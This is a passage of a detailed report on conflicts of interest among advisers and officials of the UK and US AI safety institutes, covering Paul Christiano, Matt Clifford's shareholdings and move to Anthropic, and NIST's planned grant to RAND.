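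The progress report introduced Christiano as a co-founder of ARC and, about a page later, announced the partnership with ARC Evals without noting the connection. The Citizens noted it, although it named ARC itself as the partner. ARC has no shareholders, so Christiano could not have made money from a rise in its value. But a government partnership brings a small testing group prestige and access to officials, and perhaps fees, which the taskforce did not disclose.

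The taskforce had a good reason to choose ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Very few other groups had done so, and the summit was eight weeks away. The usual remedy would have been for Christiano to stay out of choosing partners and for the taskforce to say so publicly. He may well have stayed out, but the taskforce published nothing about whether he did.

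The taskforce insisted that a "neutral third party" develop the tests, so that companies would not be assessing their own models. ARC Evals could fairly be called independent, since none of the developers owned it, but "neutral" was a stronger claim. It needed the developers' permission to test unreleased models, and the founder of its parent organisation had led a team at OpenAI.

The Citizens did not raise other overlaps. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the taskforce on secondment while their organisation was one of its partners. The taskforce also hired researchers with experience at two other partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. An official at a US agency who had left such a group within the past year might have had to stay out of dealings with it. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists three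 more partners, including Faculty, the AI company in which Hogarth had owned shares.

The main claims differ a good deal in how recent the interest was and in whether the person could have done anything about it:

| Claim | Kind of interest | Position in October 2023 | Could the person help the other party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's gifts to Mila (Bengio) | Research funding | Recent, institutional | Slightly, through advice on testing |
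| ServiceNow (Bengio) | Company sale and advisory role | Sale past, role current | Hardly |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant (Bengio) | Research funding | Past, institutional | Its cause, but not its income |
| Grants to the Cambridge group (Krueger) | Research funding | Partly current, institutional | Its cause, and perhaps other grantees |
| OpenAI (Christiano) | Former employer, possible shares | Job past, shares unknown | Yes, through advice on testing |
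| ARC Evals (Christiano) | Outside organisation | Current | Yes, as a government partner |

### Did shared funders narrow the agenda?

The Citizens was more concerned about the summit's agenda than about any single grant. It accused the government of concentrating on "a far-off apocalypse" and neglecting biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation. It blamed effective altruism, and also technology companies, which benefit when governments worry about future models instead of current products.

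There is good evidence that funding was concentrated. Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of the taskforce's first six partners: ARC, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the think tank RAND. Its money also reached people indirectly, through other funds and charities. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave a grant to a doctoral student of Yarin Gal, the Oxford academic who became the taskforce's research director. The Citizens did not name Gal.

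A funder can shape a field without giving anyone instructions and without anyone being dishonest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy left Bengio free to choose his safety projects, but said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. Researchers who share a funder's view of what is promising tend to keep their laboratories, and a government looking for experts a few years later will find more of them.

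In explaining its grant to Krueger, the Long-Term Future Fund regretted that AI safety drew so heavily on people influenced by effective altruism and so little on other AI researchers. It hoped a university laboratory would recruit students from outside the movement.

Defenders of these funders reply that the funders also support regulation that AI companies oppose. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required the largest developers to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Tallinn and Bengio had both signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which people acting for the technology companies would be unlikely to request.

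Three of the largest companies fought this rule, so the claim that effective altruist funders and "Big Tech" were pushing in the same direction looks weak. The Citizens could answer that large companies like regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. That may be true of some rules, but it doesn't explain why these companies opposed this one.

This reply doesn't answer the complaint about priorities, because someone can want very strict rules on catastrophic risk and still give little thought to biased hiring software. The evidence on the taskforce's priorities is mixed. The taskforce brought in the Collective Intelligence Project to develop "social evaluations", and DSIT's plan for the institute that November included societal impacts. The clearest narrowing was Peter Kyle's decision in 2025 to drop bias and freedom of speech, which he could have made regardless of who had paid for Krueger's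 students.

### Rules for staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most of the people The Citizens named were part-time or temporary, and DSIT's one-sentence statement did not fit their situation well. Taken literally, it would have required Bengio to seek British approval for new jobs in Canada after he left the advisory board. The position of permanent staff is clearer because they are civil servants.

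The taskforce said in its second progress report that it could not match industry pay, but told recruits "we can compete on mission", according to Computer Weekly. The institute recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. Irving became its chief scientist. By May 2024 the institute had over 30 technical researchers, according to its fourth progress report.

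The *Civil Service Management Code* lets officials own shares unless the nature of their work calls for limits. Officials must declare relevant holdings, including any they know their spouse or child has. They may not use official information for private gain or take part in any decision that could affect the value of their own investments. A researcher who owns part of OpenAI would therefore have to recuse themselves from decisions that could affect the value of that stake.

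What counts as a decision is less certain. Choosing what to test and what to publish can affect a company. But because the institute doesn't decide whether a company may release a model, a researcher who designs a test and drafts the findings could argue, unconvincingly, that she has decided nothing. American law avoids this problem by explicitly covering advice and recommendations. The British code also has no equivalent of the one-year American rule on former employers, so managers must judge when a new recruit may test her old company's model.

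The type of shareholding also matters. Someone who leaves Google DeepMind with Alphabet shares can sell them on any trading day, while a former OpenAI employee usually has to wait for the company to arrange a sale. OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned, until it dropped the practice in May 2024 after the news site Vox exposed it. An evaluator under such an agreement would have had a financial reason to keep bad findings quiet, and a declaration of shares alone would not have revealed it. It is unclear whether Leung or Irving kept any equity or signed such an agreement.

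Under the business appointment rules, researchers below the senior grades need approval for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Someone who had tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI would meet both criteria on joining either company. The rules are not law, so the department has little power over someone who ignores the conditions it sets.

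Much less is public about the advice officials receive on taking outside jobs than about the advice given to politicians. When Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its reasoning and conditions in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The committee closed the following month, and the Civil Service Commission took over its cases on the most senior officials. Departments publish short summaries of their advice to other senior officials, but not to junior ones, who include most of the people running tests.

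Departments publish the paid outside jobs of senior civil servants but not their investments, and they keep ordinary staff's declarations private. This is reasonable for a researcher in her twenties with a few thousand pounds of stock, but harder to defend for Leung, who has since become the prime minister's AI adviser and, in September 2026, the institute's vice-chair. DSIT published registers for Hogarth and Clifford, who came from outside the civil service. If Leung is still a civil servant, the ordinary rules would allow the Cabinet Office to keep her declaration private, even though her influence is comparable to theirs.

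The rules also do not require the institute to disclose how many of its staff own shares in frontier developers, how many have had to sell them, or how often staff have recused themselves from a test. The institute could publish those totals each year without naming anyone.

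## Matt Clifford and Saul Klein: government advisers with shares in Faculty

Matt Clifford sat on the taskforce's advisory board with Bengio and Christiano, but he had far more outside interests than either of them and more influence over British policy. Between 2022 and 2026 he held five public posts, often several at once, while remaining invested in hundreds of technology start-ups. One of these was Faculty, an AI firm that worked for the UK institute. Saul Klein, a venture capitalist on DSIT's board, also owned shares in Faculty.

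### Five public posts and a venture firm

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First with backing from DeepMind's founders. The firm recruits talented people before they have a company, helps them start one and invests in it. He kept running the firm after he entered government.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chair of ARIA, a public research funder | July 2022 to 6 November 2026 (agreed end date) |
| Prime minister's representative to the AI safety summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 |
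| Vice-chair of the UK institute's advisory board | From 3 November 2023 |
| Lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 |
| Prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 to summer 2025 |

Most of these dates come from DSIT's register of his interests, which lists him as a "member" of the advisory board in one place and as vice-chair in another.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk science in fields from neurotechnology to climate. It is not a safety institute and is not responsible for testing companies' models for the government. But its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) lists one programme director, David Dalrymple, as an unpaid adviser to the institute.

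Clifford's roles were public. When he gave evidence about the summit in November 2023, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee introduced him as the prime minister's representative, chief executive of Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA. But the government had not yet published a list of what he owned.

### What Faculty sold to the government

Faculty builds AI software for clients and advises them on how to use it, but doesn't train frontier models. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had hired Faculty for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, so its public contracts attracted suspicion well before the institute existed. Faculty built a tool for the Home Office to detect Islamic State propaganda and, during the pandemic, forecast hospital admissions for the NHS. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced Faculty as a partner.

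Clifford was therefore advising a body that worked with a company he partly owned. Advisory boards don't normally award contracts, but a vice-chair can recommend a firm or describe a need that the firm happens to meet. Faculty could also gain from wider government policy. Clifford's action plan urged public services to adopt AI much faster, and Faculty, which had worked for the government for years, was well placed to sell them the software.

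Klein co-founded the venture firm LocalGlobe and was a non-executive member of DSIT's board. Non-executives question officials about how a department is run but do not usually choose its suppliers, so he probably had less opportunity to help Faculty than Clifford did. Hogarth had also owned shares in Faculty. Three of DSIT's outside appointees had therefore invested in the same firm, which made outsiders wonder how it won its work, though the overlap may show only how small the British AI industry was.

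### The freedom-of-information request

On 12 September 2024 someone sent DSIT a Freedom of Information request about both men as shareholders in Faculty. The requester quoted an earlier assurance that the two had declared "all relevant conflicts of interest" to the permanent secretary, and asked for the declarations, correspondence about them from certain months, and the number of potential conflicts officials had identified in Clifford's work on the action plan.

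The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued its *Response* (2024) to the request on 10 October. It published Clifford's register the same day, citing the public interest, and then formally withheld his declaration because it was now available online. The request may have led the department to publish sooner than it otherwise would have. By then, Clifford had been in government roles for fourteen months, and his appointment as lead reviewer had ended.

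For Klein, the department referred the requester to a page of its annual report. The request covered only March and April 2023 in his case, and the department held no correspondence from those months between him and the permanent secretary about his declaration. They may have spoken in person or written to each other later. The requester asked about safeguards only in Clifford's case, so the answer doesn't show whether Klein had to do anything about his shares beyond declaring them.

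The department said it did not hold "a calculated total" of Clifford's conflicts and referred to the "comprehensive and robust mitigations" in his terms of appointment. A total would have meant little for someone with so many holdings, but the answer suggests that officials dealt with his portfolio as a whole rather than company by company, as they had with Hogarth's. Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, had told a House of Lords committee that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings "in detail" and were putting safeguards in place for each one (Munby 2023).

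DSIT also treated the value of Clifford's shares as personal data, so readers could see that he owned part of Faculty but not how much his stake was worth.

The February 2025 version of the register still lists forty companies in which Clifford had invested directly, including the defence company Helsing. It names four more that he held through a partnership, and six private funds. One of the funds is Plural Platform, which belongs to Hogarth's venture firm. Clifford therefore had a financial interest in Hogarth's skill as an investor while he was supposed to be advising him, and an adviser should be free to tell the chair that he is wrong. The register also discloses that a member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been seconded to DSIT.

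The register lists conditions only for Clifford's post as prime minister's adviser, which he took up in January 2025. It lists none for his seat on the institute's advisory board, although he had joined the board more than a year earlier and that post was the closest to model testing.

### Hakluyt and the companies missing from the register

In June 2024, a month before he started work on the action plan, Clifford joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund whose investments include AI companies. The fund is an offshoot of Hakluyt, a consultancy founded by former MI6 officers. It advertised its ability to help companies with "tricky regulatory challenges" and to reach decision-makers.

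His seat there was already public knowledge. openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI* mentioned it in 2024. The article was about Varun Chandra, who had helped set up the fund before he became Keir Starmer's business adviser. Chandra still had a stake in it when he and Clifford co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of large AI companies that August. Downing Street declined to comment on the stake, but a source there said that Chandra had declared all his interests and that the government would publish them in due course.

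Clifford's register did not mention Hakluyt. In January 2025, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale asked why, and DSIT replied that he had left the fund, although its website still listed him. The fund then told the newsletter that he had stepped down the previous week, around the time the questions began. Clifford said that the role was unpaid, and that he had attended no board meetings and had not advised on any AI company.

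If so, Clifford had little to gain from the role. He had also apparently told DSIT about it, which would make the omission the department's fault. But the code of conduct also covers perceived conflicts, and a seat at an AI investment fund is an obvious one for the author of a national AI plan. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the decision not to publish everything a "failure of government". DSIT updated the register twice in February 2025, after the story appeared, but the entry for previous outside roles still reads "None declared".

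There was a bigger gap in the disclosures about Entrepreneur First. DSIT listed Clifford's shares in the firm but not most of the companies in which the firm owned shares, apparently because the department considered that information commercially sensitive. One of these companies was Accurx, which had earned at least £27 million in four years from selling messaging and appointment software to the NHS. Entrepreneur First held about 12 per cent of Accurx for Clifford and other investors. The register listed him as an unpaid director of Accurx but did not show this indirect financial interest. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy related to the company's business.

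Two months later the newsletter obtained the full list through another freedom-of-information request. According to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies. If DSIT could release the list in March, its reasons for withholding it in January can't have been very strong.

Most start-ups fail, and a small stake in one of several hundred gives an adviser hardly any reason to favour it. A more serious concern is that these companies share an interest in some government policies, and some were lobbying to advance that interest. At least eight belonged to or worked with the Startup Coalition, an industry group partly funded by Google, and Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board. The coalition supported the government's proposal to let AI developers use copyrighted work without first asking permission. Clifford's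 action plan had also recommended looser rules on text and data mining, the copying of works so that computers can analyse them.

Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the House of Lords, called the government's copyright consultation "fixed" in favour of AI companies. Her criticism was more about whose advice ministers sought than about Clifford's shareholdings, and he might well have favoured looser copyright rules even if he had owned no shares. Neither Clifford nor DSIT had replied to the newsletter's questions about the list by the time it published its story.

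A source in the technology industry also complained to the newsletter that ministers had accepted all fifty of Clifford's recommendations on the day the plan came out. An adviser's interests matter less if officials without those interests examine the advice before ministers adopt it. The government had held the plan for some months, and such officials may have examined it in that time, but accepting every recommendation gave the public little sign that they had.

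### The conditions of January 2025

Ministers directly appointed Clifford as the prime minister's adviser, an unpaid post, as Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Matt Clifford*. Clifford's conditions are much more detailed than Hogarth's.

They cover any company whose main business, or a significant part of it, is developing or deploying AI applications, training AI models, making AI safety tools, developing digital skills in the UK, or providing computing power and digital infrastructure. That includes a large part of any technology investor's portfolio, and presumably Code First Girls, a coding-education company that Clifford co-founded.

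He could not make new investments in companies within the scope or take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them. He needed written permission from the permanent secretary to change the size of an existing holding. If he got permission to sell, the permanent secretary could also decide whether he could keep any gain above the holding's value on the day before his appointment began. He also had to stay out of every public procurement decision, whichever companies were bidding. Hogarth's equivalent condition applied only to companies in which he had a financial interest, so applying it required knowing what he owned.

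A separate rule applied to funds in which Clifford was a passive minority investor. He could not add to or reduce his stake if his share of any single company in the fund's portfolio was worth more than about £2,500. Suppose he had £100,000 in a venture fund that had divided its money equally among 25 companies. His share of each would be worth £4,000, so he could not change his investment while he was an adviser. If the fund had backed 50 companies, his share of each would be worth £2,000 and he could buy or sell. The rule makes sense because even a passive investor could move money in or out after learning about a policy before it became public.

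Another condition required Clifford to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions and give it no investment advice from his appointment until ten weeks after it ended. He also could not advise its portfolio companies that fell within the scope. The firm would not invest in any such company that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could release him from these limits after confirming in writing that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about policy in the area concerned.

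Ten weeks is a short time because a government adviser may know which regions will get new data centres, or which technologies the state intends to buy, many months before an announcement. The final condition partly covers this by requiring Clifford to discuss with DSIT, on leaving, what confidential information he still had and how it might affect his future investments, but it requires nothing beyond that discussion.

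| | Hogarth, 2023 | Clifford, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in scope | Four named companies | Any company with significant business in five areas |
| Existing holdings in scope | Sell, or give up any gain | Keep, but do not trade without permission |
| Price of required sales | Value in June 2023 | Faculty only: no more than the value at signing |
| Procurement | Out of decisions where he has an interest | Out of all decisions |
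| After leaving | No published limit | Ten weeks, for Entrepreneur First's investments |

### The sale of Faculty

Faculty was the only company whose shares Clifford had to sell. He promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as he could, and if he had not done so within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next. He could not sell them for more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. DSIT had judged the same company to be outside the scope of Hogarth's role, so either its view of Faculty had hardened or Clifford's wider job had made the shares harder to defend.

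Clifford's sale price was capped, whereas DSIT described a fixed price for Hogarth, so Clifford would still lose money if Faculty's value fell before he found a buyer. The date used to set the price probably mattered more than whether it was capped or fixed. Hogarth's price dated from the start of his first government post, but Clifford's dated from the agreement for his latest one, about seventeen months after he began work on the summit. In that time Faculty had become the taskforce's partner and Clifford had written a plan that encouraged the government to buy more AI. If the shares rose over those months, he could keep the gain. A cap based on their value in August 2023 would have been closer to the principle that DSIT applied to Hogarth.

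The agreement also sets out how to work out the price, which Hogarth's register does not. The parties could use Faculty's latest valuation. If Faculty had not been valued in the previous twelve months, the company and Clifford would agree on a figure and discuss it with DSIT. Clifford could therefore help set the maximum price for his own shares, although he would still need a buyer willing to pay it.

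DSIT recorded on 24 February 2025, six weeks after his appointment, that he had sold his whole stake, according to its log of changes to the register. A spokesperson had mentioned an "ongoing divestment" in January, so the sale may have begun before he signed. The quick sale makes the earlier delay harder to excuse, because he had owned the shares for more than fifteen months while sitting on the institute's board.

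### Why Clifford kept most of his shares

The conditions include no reason for letting Clifford keep nearly all his other holdings, but there are some good practical ones. Hogarth had holdings in four companies, while Clifford had them in hundreds, most of them small private businesses whose shares have no ready market. A rushed sale by a well-known early backer can also scare off other investors, which would have hurt founders who had nothing to do with government. Entrepreneur First was also Clifford's own firm, and few people would sell a business they had built to take an unpaid post that was due to last one year.

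Recusal works well when a decision concerns one company, but an adviser on AI policy spends much of his time on decisions that affect the whole industry. Cheaper computing power or looser copyright rules would help hundreds of Clifford's companies a little. One of his conditions required him to withdraw from "matters in which you have a financial interest". This would have kept him out of most of the job if taken literally, so DSIT must have understood it more narrowly.

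A defender could reply that the government wanted the British AI industry to grow and appointed someone who would benefit if it did. That defence is reasonable for measures that do little harm to other people, but much weaker for copyright, where developers may gain at the expense of writers and musicians, and for public contracts, where the money could have gone to something else.

The argument is also awkward for the UK institute, because its findings may give governments and businesses reasons to adopt AI more slowly. The adviser was to be an ambassador to leading AI companies, according to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. The institute tests some of those companies' models. Someone persuading a developer to invest in Britain has a reason not to embarrass it with a harsh evaluation, even if he owns none of its shares. DSIT said in the conditions that it did not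 "anticipate" a conflict between the adviser's post and his positions at the institute and ARIA, but he was to tell the permanent secretary if he thought one had arisen.

### From ARIA to Anthropic

Clifford left the adviser's post in the summer of 2025, about six months before his term was due to end, and the ten-week restriction ran out that autumn. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, including Britain's, as part of a policy team of about seventy, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The published conditions of January 2025 did not prevent the move, because the limit on taking other jobs had ended with his appointment and the ten-week restriction covered only investments.

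Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA and, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, of Entrepreneur First. Anthropic promised that he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company.

ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports the company's response that Clifford had taken no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executives conducted them behind an information barrier with outside lawyers. The article adds that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

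In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and work, raised a problem that was probably harder to manage than the licence. ARIA's chair may see confidential information about the companies it funds, and Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026. A chair can leave the room when Anthropic is discussed, but he can't easily forget which start-up has made a breakthrough that his employer might want to buy.

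Two parliamentary committees objected. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Three days later, Liam Byrne sent six further questions to Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked whether the government would publish its assessment and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly.

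Clifford decided on 6 September to resign as Aria chair and announced it the next day, five days after announcing the Anthropic job. He said he did not want the new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to go. Kidron, who had criticised the copyright consultation the year before, welcomed the decision and called for a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. Clifford agreed, at Reynolds's request, to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

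### The government's reply

Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered Onwurah on 18 September. His department, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, had taken over responsibility for ARIA. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, with the approval of the interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stay out of decisions that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic", and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

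The terms for his last two months were stricter. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile. He also had to raise any public stance by Anthropic that might clash with his duties as chair. ARIA would report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

The ban on partnerships is easier to enforce than recusal, because an outsider can check whether ARIA has signed a deal but not what its chair said in private. It also shifts the burden from the official to the public body, since ARIA would have to pass up a useful partnership because of its departing chair. That is tolerable for two months but would have been hard to justify for a full term. The recusal was also fairly narrow. Clifford had to withdraw from decisions on the wider AI sector only if they might give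 Anthropic a "disproportionate" benefit, so he could still take part in those that would help all developers about equally.

McDonald did not publish the conflict assessment or answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, although the resignation had just shown that recusal does not always satisfy Parliament. He announced no change to the rules, but said he had asked officials to review how his department manages conflicts of interest. This review was narrower than the one Byrne had asked about, which concerned moves into technology companies.

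Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic had gone through a more open process. The UK government published its advice on the move, noting that fourteen months had passed since he last had access to official information and that he would not advise the company on specific UK policy matters. Clifford announced his move about thirteen months after leaving Downing Street, but he was still chairing a public body, and his new job was to deal with governments, including Britain's. McDonald's account covers only whether Clifford could combine that job with his role at ARIA, not whether he should take it so soon after advising the prime minister.

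Darling called for a legal cooling-off period for people who move from making AI policy to the companies it affects. A one-year ban starting when Clifford left his post as the prime minister's adviser would have expired shortly before he joined Anthropic, so only a longer ban would have delayed his move.

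## The US institute: the RAND award and Paul Christiano's appointment

The first American dispute was about grants and began before the US institute had a director. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about research money the new institute planned to give to outside groups. Three months later, a second, more personal dispute began over reports that NIST was about to hire Paul Christiano, who had sat on the UK taskforce's advisory board.

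### The House committee's letter

The lawmakers objected to how NIST had chosen its partners. On 2 November, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST officials told committee staff that the agency intended to fund two groups without apparent competition or public notice. They did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for committee staff on 11 December. A spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, gave Politico this chronology in an interview for *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

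Federal law encourages agencies to award grants competitively but does not always require it, so the plan was not necessarily unlawful. It was still a poor way for a new institute to begin. In a competition, officials must write down their criteria and compare several applicants against them, which makes it much easier to show later that the winner did not get the money through its connections.

The lawmakers also doubted the quality of the research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, reproduces their main complaints: AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by answering expert critics, and researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. The lawmakers thought good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop.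 They asked NIST to brief them on its plans and to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federal research.

The executive order set short deadlines and NIST had little money or staff for the work, so it almost certainly needed outside help. The lawmakers answered that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right."

The letter does not identify either group. A footnote cites a RAND study on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, but this doesn't show that RAND was to receive a grant. The passages that Foushee's office published contain no accusation of a conflict of interest.

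### RAND and its funders

Politico cited two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a large technology company, who said that RAND was one of the two intended recipients. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, and nobody publicly identified the other group. The policy professional's employer may have had reasons to resent RAND's influence over AI rules, so the claim is plausible but not certain.

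According to the same article, RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics counted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, among the effective altruists in Washington. Both unnamed sources thought the committee's worries about RAND came from this connection and from RAND's growing interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

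RAND earns most of its income from government contracts, so it could have survived without Open Philanthropy's grants. The grants probably mattered much more to its AI researchers, who might have had far less to spend without them. As with David Krueger's grants, a NIST award to RAND would have helped Open Philanthropy's cause without adding to its income.

RAND's part in the executive order was a more direct problem. Politico reported that senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the order, which gave NIST much of its new AI work. If the agency then paid RAND for some of that work, RAND would have benefited from a policy it had helped to write. Federal procurement rules generally bar contractors from competing for a contract if they drafted its specification. Those rules don't apply to research grants, and advising on a presidential order is quite different from writing the terms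 of one award. But an open competition would have addressed most of the suspicion, and the only significant drawback would have been delay.

NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made." Its spokesperson would not say whether officials had told the committee about RAND. If officials had told the committee in November of a plan to fund two particular groups, the reply suggests the agency was retreating from it.

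RAND did not at first answer questions about a partnership. After Politico's article appeared, RAND spokesperson Erin Dick said that the committee had misrepresented the biosecurity report and that it had been through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. Her reply appears in *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a garbled copy of an updated version of the story. RAND and the committee could both be right, because the reviews a think tank arranges for its own reports differ from an academic journal's peer review.

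It is unclear whether NIST made the award. In March 2024 VentureBeat still described it as a potential grant. That September Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, asked Matheny for a list of every federal grant and contract related to AI or disinformation that RAND had received since January 2021. A full answer would have shown whether NIST made the award. Cruz's letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) describes two Homeland Security awards to RAND but none from NIST.

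Cruz mainly accused RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor Americans, and he cited RAND's links to AI companies as support. Some of his claims about those links were out of date or wrong. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran it. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors. Anthropic had announced that Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

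His departure came in the same month as the House letter, though nothing shows that one caused the other. It ended his formal tie to a company that the US institute would soon be testing. RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy and Matheny's time in government continued to draw criticism. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined how he had recruited staff while working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, and reported that he and the recruits had ties to a non-profit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic.

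### Reports of a revolt at NIST

VentureBeat's March 2024 article was about Christiano, another of the Anthropic trust's first five members. At least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" told the publication that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the US institute. One of them said officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anybody. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly ordered the appointment, and employees feared that his association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity.

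The article contains no estimate of how many people had threatened to leave. Its two sources may have known of a large revolt or may only have been describing their own unhappiness. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but had received no replies when it published.

Any revolt must have been mostly among scientists elsewhere in NIST, because the institute had hardly any staff. A former member recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that he joined on the same day as Christiano and was roughly the institute's fifth employee. So the objectors may have worried more about NIST's reputation than about working for Christiano. NIST can't force companies to use most of its standards, so its influence depends on companies believing that its measurements are impartial.

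Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the appointment. The executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and he thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that. On X he wrote that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the order's deadlines required it. But he also sympathised with scientists being asked to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would lead NIST to lose its best people.

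Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, when she also named four other members of the leadership team, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

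No NIST employee publicly resigned. Ars Technica looked for employees who had announced that they might resign and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so someone could have left quietly. The threat to resign may also have been real in March but faded after the scientists met Christiano or saw that he was coming anyway.

### Christiano's ties and the rules on recusal

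The press focused on Christiano's opinions, but he also had ties to organisations that the institute might test, fund or work with. American ethics law treats some of these ties much more strictly than others, and the tie that drew the most attention was not the one it treats most strictly.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. The one-year rule on former employers had stopped applying to OpenAI well before he entered government, so he could test its models immediately unless he or NIST's ethics officials decided that his work there would still make a reasonable person doubt his impartiality.

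The answer would be different if Christiano still held shares in OpenAI. The criminal statute on financial interests would then have barred him from any matter that affected the value of those shares, with no time limit, until he sold them or received a waiver. DSIT did not answer Byline Times's question about his shares in 2023, and nothing published since appears to settle it.

His link to Anthropic was more recent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members that would eventually choose a majority of the company's board. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, and Christiano was a trustee until April 2024, when he left to join the institute. If he had stayed on as a trustee, the criminal statute would have treated the trust's financial interests as his own.

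Those interests were small. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust owns a special class of Anthropic shares that gives it votes but very little claim on the company's money. Its duty was to balance the interests of Anthropic's stockholders against the public's. A defender could argue that such a trustee is a check on the company, so a government evaluator with the same background would be unlikely to favour it.

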